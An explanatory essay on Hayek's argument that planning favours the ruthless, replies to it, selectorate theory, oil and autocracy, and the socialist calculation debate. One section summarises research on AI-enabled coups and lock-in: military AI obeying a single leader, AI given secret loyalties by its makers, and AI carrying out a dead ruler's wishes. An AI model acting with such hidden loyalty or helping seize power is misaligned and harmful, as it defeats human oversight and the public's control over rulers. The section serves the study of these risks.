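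Hayek also argued that a totalitarian state needs people to spy, deceive and intimidate, however its leader first won support. Decent people avoid those jobs or do them badly, so a readiness to do bad things "becomes a path to promotion and power". He quotes the Chicago economist Frank Knight, who thought people who dislike power were about as likely to end up running a collectivist state as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

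Selection of this kind can be fast, but its outcome depends almost entirely on how much the work rewards ruthlessness. Suppose one junior official in ten is ruthless, and at each promotion a ruthless official is twice as likely to move up as a scrupulous one. The odds that an official is ruthless start at 1 to 9 and double with each promotion. After three promotions they are 8 to 9, so 47 per cent of the officials at that level are ruthless, and after five the share is 78 per cent. If ruthlessness improved an official's chances by only a tenth, five promotions would raise the share from 10 to about 15 per cent.

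This calculation would apply equally to a criminal gang, a royal court or a company that promotes bullies. The posts Hayek listed were in the Gestapo, the SS, the concentration camps and the propaganda ministry, which existed to crush or mislead people rather than to plan production. An office that sets production quotas would probably reward arithmetic and flattery. Planning favours the ruthless to the extent that it needs force, for example to move workers against their will or to take grain from peasants who refuse to sell it. Hayek believed that a full plan would need force because people would not agree on its aims. If he was right, such a plan would favour the ruthless, but this conclusion depends on his belief and is not independent evidence for it.

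A planned economy differs from other hierarchies because it has no competing employers. A manager who refuses a cruel order in a private firm can look for work at another, and the firm's staff and customers can leave too, but an official who refuses the planning authority has nowhere else to go. The people at the top can also do more harm, so ruthless people would be more dangerous there even if every hierarchy promoted them at the same rate. The American political scientist Benjamin Lippincott wrote that a planning board would have no more power than private boards of directors exercise collectively. Hayek answered that directors who don't act together have no collective power to exercise, and he was surely right. A hundred separate boards can't shut one person out of all work the way a single planning board can.

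### The replies of 1944 and 1945

John Maynard Keynes, Britain's most influential economist, read Hayek's book on a ship to the Bretton Woods conference in 1944 and wrote to him. Skidelsky (2020), in *Keynes v Hayek*, quotes his "deeply moved agreement" with virtually all of its moral and philosophical position, then turns to his objections. Keynes complained that Hayek admitted a line had to be drawn between state action and free enterprise but gave no guidance on where. He also thought Britain almost certainly needed more planning. A reader's comment on Marginal Revolution's *Keynes on planning, coda* (2011) reports his view that moderate planning would be safe if the people carrying it out had the right moral outlook and as many leaders and followers as possible shared Hayek's values, because "dangerous acts can be done safely in a community which thinks and feels rightly."

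Econlib (2014) objects that Keynes assumed the best people would be in charge, when Hayek had tried to explain why the worst would be. That is a fair criticism of part of the letter, but Keynes asked for good followers as well as good leaders, and voters who care about liberty are a check on leaders who don't. He also defended only "moderate" planning, which Hayek's staffing argument does not describe. The harder question is whether such a community would keep its values. Skidelsky (2006), in *Hayek versus Keynes*, says that Keynes in effect accused Hayek of having no short-period theory of statesmanship, while Hayek accused Keynes of being blind to the long-term consequences of dangerous acts. Keynes's remedy was to restore right moral thinking, which would not be enough if decades of planning wore it away again.

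Evan Durbin, the Labour economist, replied in the *Economic Journal* in 1945 that Hayek had misunderstood what socialists meant by planning. Durbin wanted public bodies to make economic decisions with the whole community in view and to change them when circumstances changed, rather than follow a rigid schedule for the whole economy. He agreed that a government could impose comprehensive planning of production, consumption and labour only by "dictatorship and terror" (quoted by Benzecry and colleagues). He thought British history supported him, and that Germany had lacked the necessary "tolerance and self-restraint". In a 1940 book on democratic socialism, he had called the survival of democracy under socialism "a purely empirical issue". His evidence there included the Reform Act of 1832 and the later extensions of the vote, when Britain's ruling class gave up privileges without a civil war.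 Those episodes are encouraging about British politics, but they involved no economic plan.

In *Freedom Under Planning* (1945), the social scientist Barbara Wootton defined freedom as the ability to do what you want and planning as a public authority's conscious choice of economic priorities, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson's *The Bookshelf*. These definitions let one ask which particular freedoms a plan would restrict. A target for steel, for example, gives no reason to ban a church or a newspaper. The reviewer found the most specific conflict in wage bargaining, because planned production means planned wages, and unions that can strike for any wage they like can disrupt the plan. Hayek would have said that a government that fixes pay is already close to directing labour.

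Durbin and Wootton both thought that parliament could set the broad aims of a plan and dismiss planners who served it badly. This is a better answer than Hayek allowed. Shareholders can sack a board of directors without being able to run the company. Members of parliament who want three different plans can still agree that the present planners have failed, so the circle of majorities need not keep those planners in office. Hayek's own observation that people agree more easily on what they are against supports this, since members voting for dismissal need only oppose the present planners.

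Parliament's power to dismiss officials works well when everyone can see failure, as when a central bank lets inflation rise too high. But if a planning board misses its housing target, it can reply that the steel went to hospitals, and parliament would need the board's own figures to tell whether this was a sensible choice or an excuse. Parliament could hire independent auditors and set a few published targets, but the board would then have good reason to meet those targets and neglect everything else. Control over a few priorities might be enough to prevent tyranny as long as elections stayed honest, but it would not give the public control over most of the board's decisions.

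The angriest reply came from the political scientist Herman Finer, whose *Road to Reaction* (1945) called Hayek's book "the most sinister offensive against democracy" in decades. To Finer, democracy meant government fully responsible to the people, and he saw in Hayek a distaste for ordinary men and women. Hayek had given him some grounds by writing that he did not want to make a fetish of democracy, and that limits keep power from being arbitrary, whatever its source. But fully responsible government protects the majority from officials and does much less for a typesetter whose petition most of her fellow citizens dislike. Hayek was right that she needs limits on what even a popular government may do to her.

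### Did Hayek think it was inevitable?

The replies raise the question of what Hayek was predicting. His introduction can be read either way, but he is clearer in chapter 10, where he says that a democratic statesman who sets out to plan economic life will soon have to choose between "assuming dictatorial powers or abandoning his plans". So he thought a country could not complete a full plan and stay democratic, but he did not think a country that started one was bound to finish it. The Cato Institute (2021) reports a similar reading from Caldwell, that the argument is logical, not historical.

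Many readers understood Hayek differently. Paul Samuelson, whose textbook taught several generations of students, presented the book as a prediction that government intervention would lead step by step to the loss of political freedom. In his preface to the 1976 edition, Hayek denied saying that any movement towards socialism was bound to end in totalitarianism. In 1980 he wrote to Samuelson and called the allegation a "malicious distortion".

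In a 1956 preface, Hayek conceded that six years of socialist government in Britain had produced nothing like a totalitarian state. But he said that critics who took this as a refutation had missed one of his main points. The most important change was a slow alteration in the character of the people, which might take one or two generations. Crooked Timber's *Hayek and the Welfare State, Yet Again* (2012) quotes this passage against an admirer who had argued that Sweden stayed free because of its citizens' natural love of liberty. Hayek could not have used that defence, because he thought extensive government control would gradually destroy that love. In a 1976 preface, he wrote that the welfare state brings about much the same results as socialism, only "more slowly, indirectly and imperfectly".

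Farrant and McPhail have built the most careful case against Hayek. As the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2011) summarises it, Hayek's mechanism would have worked in England only if the planners there preferred totalitarianism to liberalism, because planners who valued liberty more would have given up the plan before a demagogue could take it over. Farrant and McPhail found this view of the British socialists both wrong and insulting. Caldwell replied that Hayek's 1944 book was about full state ownership (Offsetting Behaviour, 2010), and Farrant and McPhail continued the dispute in *A Response to Caldwell on F. A. Hayek* (2011). Peter Boettke had defended Hayek on different grounds in *On Reading Hayek*, describing tyranny as an unintended consequence of socialist policy. If that is right, the planners' good intentions don't refute Hayek, because his argument assumed them from the start.

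Boettke is right that Hayek never accused British socialists of wanting tyranny, but good intentions still matter if the planners can see where they are heading and turn back. Hayek thought turning back would get harder the further a country went. He also noticed that the people who start a plan may not be the ones who finish it. In Germany and Italy, he wrote, socialist parties shrank from the methods their programme required and refused to take responsibility for government, while the fascists were willing to use those methods. In his account, impatient voters and a ruthless newcomer finally make the choice. Farrant and McPhail's planners could therefore love liberty and still lose control of events if they retreated too late or the public punished them for retreating.

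Samuelson's version of the argument leaves out the choice to abandon the plan. Farrant and McPhail's broader reading, in which the 1944 warning also covers the welfare state, has a basis in Hayek. His remark about Germany in 1928 shows that he thought a state could control nearly everything well before it owned everything. The later prefaces extend the prediction over generations and apply it to the welfare state, where it becomes very hard to test. Caldwell concedes that such open-ended predictions can be verified but never falsified, and he prefers to call Hayek's view of the welfare state a warning.

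## Why a ruler who controls the economy is hard to remove

A ruler can become entrenched without being cruel or ideological. Suppose the head of a planned economy is a mild man who cares only about staying in office. He can use the jobs, flats and supplies he hands out to keep the supporters he needs and leave his rivals with nothing. If he is too scrupulous to do this, he is more likely to lose office to someone who isn't. This pressure comes from his position, so it would exist even if Hayek were wrong about the sort of person who rises under a plan.

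### Why a few supporters stay loyal

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow worked out the logic, known as selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), an earlier and shorter account, describes every political system by two numbers, the sizes of its selectorate (S) and its winning coalition (W). The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose backing the ruler needs to stay in office, and its members share whatever privileges the ruler hands out.

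When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate, meaning the people with a say in choosing the ruler, consisted of 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq let every adult vote, but he needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own clan. Soviet leaders also relied on a small group drawn from a very large selectorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to the top, and they could easily replace a disloyal colleague.

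An example with invented figures shows why supporters are loyal when W is small and S is large. A ruler has £1 billion a year to spend on privileges. He needs 1,000 supporters (W) and can draw them from a selectorate of 1,000,000 (S). A rival asks one of the supporters to defect. The rival would control the same budget, so he can offer her up to £1 million for his first year. He can't credibly promise her anything for later years, because once in office he will want to fill the coalition with people he prefers. If he picks them at random, her chance of keeping a place is W/S, or 1 in 1,000.

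If everyone expects the next government to last ten years, and the present ruler pays each supporter p a year, staying is worth 10p to a supporter. Defecting is worth £1 million in the first year, and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of p in each of the next nine. She stays if 10p is more than £1,000,000 + 0.009p, so just over £100,000 a year is enough to keep her. The ruler can therefore keep all 1,000 supporters for about £100 million a year and spend the other £900 million as he likes.

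Now let W be 500,000, or half of S. The rival can offer each supporter only £2,000, but a defector has an even chance of keeping her place. A supporter stays loyal if 10p is more than £2,000 + 4.5p, so the ruler must pay each one about £364 a year, or about £182 million a year in total.

The difference becomes much larger if the ruler also spends on things that everybody can use. A ruler with half a million supporters can often do more for them by building hospitals than by sending each of them £364. But nobody can shut a defector out of a public hospital, so she risks nothing by backing a rival who promises a better one. If all the benefits were public, the ruler would have to match the full £1 billion that the rival could spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect leaders with large coalitions to work harder for the public and still lose office more often. A ruler with a small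 coalition who spends on growth instead of bribes gives his supporters a reason to look for a better offer.

The theory applies to all autocracies, but supporters have more to lose by defecting when the ruler controls the whole economy. A minister who breaks with the ruler of a market economy may lose his post but still find a seat on a company's board. If such a job, worth £50,000 a year, is open to anyone who loses their place in the coalition of 1,000, the ruler must pay each member about £145,000 to stay loyal, up from about £100,000. A planner who abolishes private companies removes that alternative and can pay the lower amount again. He can also turn almost anything into a privilege, including a telephone line or a child's university place.

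Time in office also makes a ruler harder to remove. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that a new ruler with a small coalition is in danger at first, because supporters who suspect he is about to replace them have strong reason to defect. Once he has finished replacing people, those who remain can be fairly sure of their places, and he becomes very secure.

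Political scientists have disputed the statistical evidence for the theory. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that the original tests left out other features of democracy, which may have caused the effects attributed to coalition size. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but argued from new tests that coalition size does predict what governments provide.

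*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises a more awkward problem, which is that W and S are hard to identify in dictatorships where no working institution decides who takes power. In June 1957 most of the Soviet party's Presidium, a body of about a dozen people, voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev as leader, but the Central Committee, which was roughly ten times as large, overruled them. Few people could have said beforehand which of the two was the winning coalition. The arithmetic therefore explains why insiders hesitate better than it predicts when a particular ruler will fall.

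### Money that needs nobody's consent

A ruler also has to pay for his coalition. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that kings who needed taxes had to bargain with the people who paid them, and that parliaments gained their power this way. A government that owns every enterprise can raise money without such bargaining. The Soviet state raised much of its revenue from the profits of its own firms and from a tax hidden in shop prices, without asking voters to approve either.

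Bueno de Mesquita and Smith link repression to a ruler's source of revenue. A ruler who fears a revolt can improve public services, or he can make it harder for people to organise by restricting newspapers, meetings and communications. But merchants use the same telephones as protesters, so the restrictions also damage trade. A ruler who depends on taxing trade therefore loses revenue, while one who depends on oil or foreign aid loses very little, because that income keeps coming in however little his citizens produce.

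Oil states are therefore the best available test. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of national income, predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He adjusted for the country's wealth, religion, previous score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This is consistent with the money mattering because of who receives it, since farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private growers.

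Ross also found that governments which raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, so the tax bargain explains at most a small part of that effect. Some specialists doubt that it explains anything in the Middle East, the region with the most oil. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes there had led to rural revolts but not to demands for democracy.

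The larger difficulty is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in much more than oil. A stricter method compares each country only with itself at other dates, which removes the influence of its fixed characteristics. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he did this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this their main method in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they counted only eight that resources might have harmed politically.

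In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data, allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. They agreed that there was little sign of a curse before then. Most of the long record cannot be used to test oil's effect anyway, because no country produced even $100 of it per head (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of those producing over $500 per head. Andersen and Ross added that the 53 countries could not settle the matter without a comparison group. Most of the 53 had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy.

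Their explanation concerns state ownership. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, mostly in the 1970s. So oil seems to have begun protecting dictators when their governments took control of the money. This timing supports the view that ownership is what matters, but the price of oil also leapt in 1973 and 1979. Governments gained a larger share of a much larger sum, and it is hard to tell how much each change helped dictators stay in power.

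The dispute has continued since. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of three measures of democracy. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, suspect that the list of countries is misleading. A small Gulf monarchy may owe its independence to its oil. If similar monarchies without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours, they are missing from the data, which will then overstate how much oil helps monarchs. Ross's own results give some reason for this concern. When he controlled for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent, though it remained significant.

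Oil money has probably helped existing autocracies survive since about 1980. The evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies is much weaker. Norway set up a state oil company in 1972 and is no less free today. This pattern fits the claim that economic control entrenches tyranny better than the claim that it creates tyranny.

Even so, the evidence from oil states probably overstates how safe a planner would be. A few thousand workers, many of them foreigners, can keep an oil kingdom's revenue flowing. A Soviet planner could raise money without anyone's consent, but he still needed miners to dig coal.

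### Rich opponents and unwelcome inventions

Friedman argued that a dissenter could not find a patron in a country where only high officials had large incomes. An organised opposition has the same problem, since it needs money for premises, salaries and food for prisoners' families. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar had to take account of their merchants. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made both governments less accountable to those merchants.

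Ross tried to test the wider idea that a large state leaves no room for independent groups. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the government's share of the economy went with a democracy score about a third of a point lower. But he had no direct measure of independent groups, and government size is a poor substitute, as France's pensions show. Allowing for government size left the effect of oil almost unchanged, so government size can't be the main reason for that effect.

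A ruler is safer preventing rich opponents from arising than fighting them later. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why a ruler would block an invention that made his country richer and gave him more to tax. They argued that economic change can also weaken whatever advantage keeps him in power, for example by moving people to cities or enriching a new class of owners.

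Suppose a ruler collects £10 billion a year and has a 5 per cent chance of losing office. Building a railway would raise his revenue to £12 billion and his risk to 25 per cent. His expected revenue would fall from £9.5 billion to £9 billion, so he is better off without the railway. A more secure ruler, whose risk would rise only from 1 to 2 per cent, would build it. So would a ruler whose competitors were so strong that he had an even chance of losing office whether or not he built it. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that rulers are most likely to block progress when they are entrenched but still have something to fear. Their examples include nineteenth-century Austria and Russia, where governments held back railways and factories partly because they feared revolution. Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War, when backwardness began to look like the greater danger.

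State ownership removes much of this dilemma. Stalin could build steelworks as fast as he liked because no steel magnate would own them. A planner has to block only those changes that let people earn or communicate without him, such as private trade. Soviet offices kept their photocopiers locked up for this reason. Unlike the Austrian emperor, he can therefore industrialise without creating a class that might pay for an opposition.

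### Rivals, heirs and people who refuse

Khrushchev's colleagues failed to remove him in 1957 but voted him out in October 1964, and he retired. The party still had a monopoly on power, and planners still ran their ministries. So insiders can threaten a ruler without helping the public, and a country can change rulers several times while the same small group controls the economy.

A dictator can promise insiders a share of power and break the promise later. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Beatriz Magaloni argues that a ruling party makes the promise more believable because it gives people other than the dictator some control over who gets which post. She uses this to explain why party autocracies outlast military ones. Barbara Geddes had attributed the same difference to the generals' aims, since some regard political power as temporary and most want to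 keep the army united. On Magaloni's account, regimes last longest when the ruler has accepted some limits, so the ruler may be less secure than the regime.

A ruler does not always become safer with time, although selectorate theory suggests otherwise. Gilli and Li (2021) discuss long-serving dictators in Iran, Zimbabwe and Egypt whose policies got worse until a revolt, a coup or both removed them. The two findings are partly compatible, because each year in office makes supporters surer of their share of the benefits a ruler distributes, while years of bad policy can shrink the total.

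Even the most secure ruler eventually dies. Naming an heir gives his ambitious supporters somebody else to serve, but if he doesn't name one, they will fight over the succession. His successor has to start with a coalition whose members don't yet know whether he will keep them.

The other great weakness is that a plan needs millions of people to carry it out. A model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows how quickly their obedience can collapse. In a group of a hundred miners, one might be willing to strike alone, another once one person has walked out, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for ninety-nine. The first miner walks out, the others follow one by one, and soon all hundred are on strike. If the threat of losing their jobs and flats makes every miner wait for one more person than before, nobody strikes. But the miners are still almost as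 angry, and a single newcomer willing to strike alone would bring out all hundred.

So a sole employer's threats can work very well for years and then fail within days. Soldiers ordered to fire on the miners are in the same position. Each is more likely to obey if he expects the others to, and the ruler is safe only as long as they all keep expecting one another to obey.

### Whether AI would end rulers' dependence on people

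*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what would happen if rulers no longer needed these people. It argues that AI able to do all human work could preserve a detailed set of goals unchanged, by correcting copying errors as computers already do, and could staff institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years. The careers charity 80,000 Hours applies the idea to dictators. War, resistance and failed successions have brought down dictatorships in the past, and a ruler might use AI to guard against each of them, even leaving it in charge after his death. The charity roughly estimates the chance of such a permanent dictatorship arising in the next century or so at below 1 per cent.

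Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that if AI does most of the work, governments and companies will live on its output as Gulf rulers live on oil, and will have little reason to invest in their people or listen to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming that anyone intends harm. In their view, economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to function, and competition will push even reluctant leaders to replace people with machines.

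The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the officials and managers between a ruler and the public. He distinguishes work that people could do from home during the pandemic, by sending and receiving information, from work that they had to do in person. Nineteenth-century inventions replaced muscle power and created more information work, and the educated middle class that did it may have helped democracy spread. Myerson fears that AI will reverse this, because a machine can learn any job that a person does over the internet. Large organisations would then grow larger while fewer people directed them. A ruler would have fewer clerks who could leak a document or delay an order, though he would still need electricians and nurses.

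In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a leader seize power without the cooperation of soldiers. A coup has always needed many people, any of whom might refuse to take part. Military AI that obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. So would AI with a secret loyalty built in by its makers, or a small group's exclusive access to AI capable of planning the takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, partly to stop any one group from gaining such an advantage.

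Very little of this has happened yet.

| Step in the argument | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A state can watch many people with few watchers | Observed |
| Large organisations need fewer people to direct them | Forecast |
| Governments live on AI's output instead of their people's work | Forecast |
| Machines replace soldiers and police who might refuse | Forecast, though AI already helps armies choose targets |
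| AI carries out a dead ruler's wishes | Forecast |

In *1984*, George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state, people still sit behind the screens that watch everybody. The evidence for the first step comes from real systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* examines six AI systems that police forces, welfare offices and armies have used, in countries from the United States and the Netherlands to Russia and China. People still make the arrests, but the study finds that weak compliance by the officials who use these systems often makes human oversight meaningless. Officials may therefore stop being a check on a ruler even while they remain in their posts. Myerson's own phrase, "informed speculation", is about right for the later steps.

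Some writers expect AI to leave rulers more dependent or less secure. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, argue that even very advanced AI gives no reason to expect a bureaucracy without people. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes both an Orwellian scenario and a hopeful one in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Such checking would help most where voters can still act on what they learn.

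Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that authoritarian states are as exposed to autonomous AI as democracies are. He thinks AI is becoming a source of power that no law can restrain, and that any government that builds it into its police and ministries is handing over control. He compares it to polluted air, which no autocrat can stop at the border. This too is largely a forecast, and it would be bad for everyone if it came true, because the ruler would lose power without his subjects becoming freer.

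A ruler has reason to worry even if the machines do exactly what their makers intend. If one AI system replaces 10,000 officers, he no longer has to fear that they will refuse orders, but he depends completely on the people who train and maintain the system, and any of them could secretly make it loyal to somebody else. Selectorate theory suggests that these people would not be very loyal. Suppose he needs 20 engineers and only 40 people in the country can do the work. W is tiny, but W/S is one half, so an engineer who backs a rival has a good chance of keeping her place. The ruler can't threaten to replace her with one of a million others, as a Soviet leader could. Another member of the same small circle might overthrow him quite easily, but the public would have no more say over the next ruler than it had over him.

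## Calculating a plan without markets

Ludwig von Mises thought that a ruler who controlled a whole economy would have no rational way to decide how it should make things. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he called socialism "the abolition of rational economy". The most serious replies since then have been mathematical.

### Mises's argument

Mises granted that socialist officials might know exactly which goods people needed most. He also granted that people could swap their rations, and that if one cigar regularly traded for five cigarettes, the officials would have a price for cigars. Money could still be used for these exchanges. His argument concerns only capital goods, and it has four steps.

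1. Under socialism the community owns all capital goods.
2. A single owner has nobody to trade with, so nobody buys or sells capital goods.
3. Prices come from buying and selling, so capital goods have no prices.
4. Without prices, planners can't add up the steel, coal and labour that each method of production uses, so they can't tell which method costs least.

Mises gave the example of a railway. A new line makes it cheaper to carry some goods, but without prices officials can't tell whether the saving is worth more than the cost of building and running the line. They can still order the line to be built, but he thought the order would rest on a vague guess.

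Mises made some exceptions. The head of a farming household can do without prices because he can watch production from start to finish. A state railway in a market economy can use the prices that other people's trading produces. If economic life repeated itself exactly every year, planners could keep copying what the last market economy had done. But he thought no real economy repeated itself that way, and that the move to socialism would upset the old pattern anyway by changing what people could afford.

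Marx's followers hoped to avoid prices by counting everything in hours of labour. Mises answered with an example of two products that each take ten hours in total. One needs eight hours of work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce, and the other needs nine hours and one unit. The two products are therefore equal when counted in labour, although one uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Other socialists wanted the state's coal industry to sell coal to its iron industry. Mises replied that no real price could form unless each industry owned what it sold, and that this would mean ownership by groups of workers rather than by the community.

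Mises's argument is weakest where he infers that without prices there is no way to compare costs. He needed to show that nothing else could serve the same purpose as prices, and he came close to admitting that something might. He wrote that officials might value a means of production by working out what people would lose if it were withdrawn. He denied only that they could express such values in a common unit, as a market does with money.

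### Barone's ministry

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had dealt with much of this twelve years earlier. In a 1908 article, he imagined a ministry that owns a country's land and capital and wants to make its people as well off as possible. Hayek included a translation in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a collection he edited. Bradley and Mosca (2014) write in *Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'* that many economists have cited the article but few have read it.

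In Barone's model, a ministry runs the economy and abolishes money, but it keeps ratios at which goods, work and the use of resources are exchanged. People choose their own purchases and savings, and each receives a share of what the state's property earns. The ministry can start with random ratios and keep correcting them until no change would bring gains large enough to compensate the losers. Barone showed that it would then be making everything at the lowest possible cost and setting each product's ratio equal to that cost. Perfect competition leads to the same two conditions, so the ministry has to solve the equations that describe a competitive market. There are as many of these equations as unknowns.

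Socialists who expected to abolish prices, rent and interest would therefore see them all return, perhaps under other names. But Barone's result also counts against Mises, because the ratios he said could not exist without private owners are well defined without them.

Barone thought that if every product required one fixed mix of inputs, the ministry could solve the equations on paper, though the work would be gigantic. But producers can vary the mix, and he thought the only way to find the cheapest was to try different ones on a large scale, keep those that worked and drop the rest. Some socialists hoped that planning would end the waste of firms that start up and fail. Barone answered that the ministry would also have to try methods that failed.

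His compatriot Vilfredo Pareto showed how large the calculation would be. A planner for an economy of 100 people and 700 goods would have to find 70,000 quantities, one for each combination of person and good, and 699 relative prices. Pareto concluded that the only practical way to solve these 70,699 equations was to observe the results of a market.

### Lange's procedure

Lange agreed that nobody would solve the equations on paper. He proposed that the managers of state firms solve them by responding to prices, following rules that Abba Lerner helped to work out. Households would still buy goods and look for jobs in ordinary markets. For everything that firms supply to one another, a planning board would do the following:

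1. Announce a price for each good.
2. Tell managers to treat the prices as fixed, to use the cheapest method they know, and to expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
3. Compare what managers want to buy with what they offer to sell.
4. Raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat.

Take a good for which demand is 100 − 2*p* and supply is 3*p*, where *p* is the price in pounds. The two are equal at £20, but the board doesn't know that and starts at £10. It then adds 0.1 times the shortage to the price.

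| Round | Price | Demand | Supply | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | £15 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| 3 | £17.50 | 65 | 52.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | £18.75 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 |

Each round closes half the remaining gap between the price and £20. If the board tried to move faster by adding 0.5 times the shortage, the price would jump from £10 to £35, creating a surplus of 75, and the next correction would take it to minus £2.50. Each swing would be 50% larger than the last, so the price would never settle.

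The right size of correction depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. In this example, a £1 price rise shrinks the shortage by five units, so a multiplier of 0.2 would reach £20 at once and anything above 0.4 would make the imbalance larger. The board has to learn the strength of the reaction for each good and allow for the effect of each price on the others, since a higher steel price raises demand for aluminium. In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with only three goods in which such corrections make prices cycle for ever. His example is an equal problem for economists who assume that real markets reach equilibrium.

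Lange's proposal answers Mises's claim that a price can form only between owners. The managers in the example own nothing but can still judge from the price how scarce the good is. Lange credited Mises with forcing socialists to take the problem seriously, and suggested that the socialist state put up a statue of Mises in its planning ministry.

### Hayek's objections

Hayek's essay in *Collectivist Economic Planning* came out the year before Lange's and was mostly about solving the equations directly. He argued that a planner couldn't treat all lathes as one kind of good, because a worn lathe in one town is no substitute for a new one in another. A plan as economical as a market would need an entry for almost every individual machine. That meant at least hundreds of thousands of equations, which nobody could solve in a lifetime with the methods of 1935. Planners would also need to know every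 useful technique, including ones an engineer would think of only when a problem arose.

Hayek turned to Lange in a 1940 article, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He accepted that trial and error could find the right prices if conditions stayed the same, but thought Lange had paid too much attention to this case. Lange never made clear how often the planning board would change its prices. Before a new price could take effect, firms would have to report a shortage, officials would have to check the reports, and everyone would have to learn the price.

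Delay matters if demand in the earlier example keeps growing, so that the right price rises by £2 between rounds. The board that adds 0.1 times the shortage closes half of the gap each round, so its price is eventually £4 too low at every check, with 20 units of unmet orders. Even with the ideal multiplier, the price is £2 too low. A gap like this is serious if a round takes a year, but hardly matters if it takes a day. Hayek himself said that markets lag behind events too, so the important question is whether the board or the market lags less.

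He also expected the board's prices to be too crude. It could set a price for a grade of steel, but not for steel that a particular factory needs by Thursday, so no manager would have a reason to pay extra to end a local shortage quickly. Ships, large machines and buildings are even harder to price, because firms make most of them to order and may never make the same one twice, so the board would have to examine every contract. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked as an economist in Moscow, wrote in a foreword to Mises's essay that the Soviet government later fixed 22 million prices.

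Hayek's objection about managers is the most serious. Costs fall in a market because someone who knows a cheaper method can start a business and undercut everyone else. Under Lange's rules nobody may undercut the official price, so a newcomer has to convince the board first. The board also decides who gets capital, and it would be lending to people with no property of their own to lose. If a project fails, officials must judge whether the risk was sensible. A manager who knows this will care more about being able to justify a decision afterwards than about getting it right, and will avoid risks that would have been worth taking.

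Large private companies have some of the same trouble, since salaried managers run most of them with other people's money. Mises had replied that such managers usually own shares or hope to. A better reply is that a rival firm can take a cautious company's customers without its permission. Computers could cut the delay in Lange's scheme from months to hours and let the board set far more prices, but they would not give managers a reason to take risks or give newcomers the right to compete.

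### What the mathematics can do

Two methods from the same period made detailed planning look more practical. The Russian-born economist Wassily Leontief, who worked in the United States, drew up tables of what each industry buys from the others. Planners can use such a table to find out how much of everything they must produce to leave a given amount for consumers. His equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

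where *x* lists total outputs, *d* lists what consumers are to receive, and *A* lists how much of each product it takes to make one unit of every other.

Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. The planner wants consumers to get 50 tonnes of coal and 90 of steel. Making only those amounts would itself use 45 tonnes of coal and 5 of steel, so the planner raises both targets to 95. Meeting those targets takes more inputs, so they rise to 97.5 tonnes of coal and 99.5 of steel, and after another round to 99.75 of each. The targets settle at 100 tonnes of each, and the planner doesn't need prices to calculate them.

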